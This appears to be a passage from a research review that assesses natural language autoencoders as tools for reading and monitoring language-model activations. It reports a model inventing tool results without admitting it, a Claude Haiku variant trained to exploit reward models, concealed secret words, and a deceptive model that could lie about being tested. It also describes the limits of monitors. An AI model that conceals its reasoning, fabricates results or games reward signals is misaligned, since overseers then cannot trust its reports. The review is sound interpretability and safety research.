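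Their third check changed the activations while keeping the prompt fixed. They computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was under test and a matched control prompt. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This is better evidence that the NLA responds to something internal. The subtraction is more informative because it reduced a signal that was there before anyone intervened, whereas the addition may only show that the NLA can read a thought the researchers put there. But the vector could also encode recognition of test formats, so the result doesn't establish that Claude believed it was being tested.

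In the blackmail evaluation, Claude's responses expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even for tokens next to the written suspicion, the NLA's explanations didn't mention it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that suspicion is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

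Asking Claude whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take much less compute than using the NLA. The stated reasons for preferring the NLA are that a question invites Claude to put together clues it hadn't used earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both are good reasons not to rely on the question alone, but Claude's answers would still make a useful baseline.

### Editing an explanation

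Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations could predict the effect of an intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, so they changed it to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrot" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference Δ, and changed the hidden state to

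h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the method worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude answered with an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than a random vector did. The behavior itself was fragile, though, and the researchers struggled to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

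The results of both experiments may depend more on the reconstructor than on the verbalizer. The reconstructor, which turns text into activations, might produce a useful direction from any reasonable description of a couplet about a rabbit. A researcher could test this by making the same edit in an explanation written by a model that saw only the first line. If the resulting vector worked as often, the steering result would not support the verbalizer's explanation.

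### A reader with only the transcript

The most obvious comparison for evaluation awareness is to show a language model the same transcript up to the same token, ask what Claude may be thinking, and score its answers with the same grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report this. If the model's answers mentioned tests about as often as the NLA's output did, and on the same transcripts, the NLA's results would not be evidence of a hidden suspicion.

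Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a transcript-only baseline on a related task. They collected surprising behaviors, edited the prompts and measured what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. An agent had to predict, from the original transcript, whether such an edit would change the behavior. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

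| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With NLA | With activation oracle | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. The NLA's explanations contained relevant clues in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% of cases where it didn't, but adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001. This is strong evidence against using NLAs to explain why a model did something. It is less direct evidence about whether NLAs can detect a suspicion, because the task concerned the effects of prompt edits.

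They also examined four case studies from the NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian. They described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every case, each model included the paper's explanation in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models, but it seems an auditor could have reached these hypotheses without reading any activations.

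Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA's explanations than when it read the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the document, so the document contained the information, but Qwen couldn't report it. Some of the NLA's advantage may come from its warm start on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model. A fairer baseline would train Qwen to write the same kind of summary directly from the text.

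### Swapped activations and planted thoughts

An NLA's verbalizer receives only the activation, so swapping activations between transcripts also swaps their explanations. The comparison therefore tests whoever interprets the explanations. If a grader finds that explanations from another conversation fit Claude's behavior equally well, the grader is supplying much of the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report this test for evaluation awareness. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly sets the chance level for reconstruction by comparing each reconstruction with mismatched activations. For a related readout, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed and swaps the activation to check that the ranking changes.

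Activations from another model provide a stronger control. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used copies of a model that had each learned to conceal a different word. The verbalizer had trained only on the original model. When three copies were given the same text, the verbalizer produced a different answer for each. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference, since both stayed the same. This is very good evidence that an NLA can read something a model has learned and isn't writing down.

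A similar experiment could test for suspicion. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that projects named "Larkspur" are always safety tests, and another copy that they are ordinary customer work. They would then give both copies the same task from a Larkspur project. Someone with only the transcript could not tell the copies apart, so an NLA that reported suspicion mainly in the first copy would have used the activations.

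Bazzani and Mossing tried several kinds of planted content. They injected vectors for 58 concepts, and the NLA could decode injected concepts, though more reliably from layers near the injection than from the layer it had trained on. It also recovered six of the concealed words better from earlier layers, which is another reason not to conclude that content is absent when the NLA fails to recover it.

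They also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", and honest transcripts produced false positives only about 1% of the time. However, the results varied greatly between training runs, and a careful reader of the transcript might also notice that the tool had failed.

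Planted thoughts may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues note that a secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it, while the cause of a natural behavior is often an ordinary part of the prompt. Simpler tools can also do well on planted content. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs did much better than methods without access to activations, but on average they did worse than a method that compares activations before and after fine-tuning and needs no training of its own.

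### The case from auditing

The best practical argument for NLAs is that they help auditors find things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

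NLAs also raised the success rate when the auditor could search all the training data. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which contained fake documents about the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA did not raise the success rate further.

Both halves of this NLA started as copies of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer's own weights contained what the fake documents had taught. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. Drawing out that knowledge is enough for an audit, which aims to find the motive by any means. To show that a particular activation contained the motive, they would also need to run the same verbalizer on activations from the ordinary Haiku, as a control like the uninformed target that Li and colleagues used.

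There is a good case for using NLAs as a source of hypotheses. An activation oracle answers a question, and the question can suggest the answer, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. In the Russian case, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before Claude used it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and they later found such examples.

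In another case, Claude reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence an output, supported this account. In both cases, the researchers' confidence came largely from evidence outside the NLA.

### Use in monitoring

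Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports that these tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

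Compute limits how much a monitor can read, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over several positions so that one explanation could cover more text. Averaging helped detect invented results, which affected a whole stretch of tokens, as long as the window was no longer than that stretch. But it made secret words harder to find, because they were mostly readable at a single position.

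False alarms are also a problem when the behavior is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a hidden deception, and a monitor catches every case but also flags 1% of the other transcripts. About ten of every eleven alerts would be false. Reviewers can check an alert about an invented tool result against the tool's records, but they may have no record of a suspicion that Claude never wrote down.
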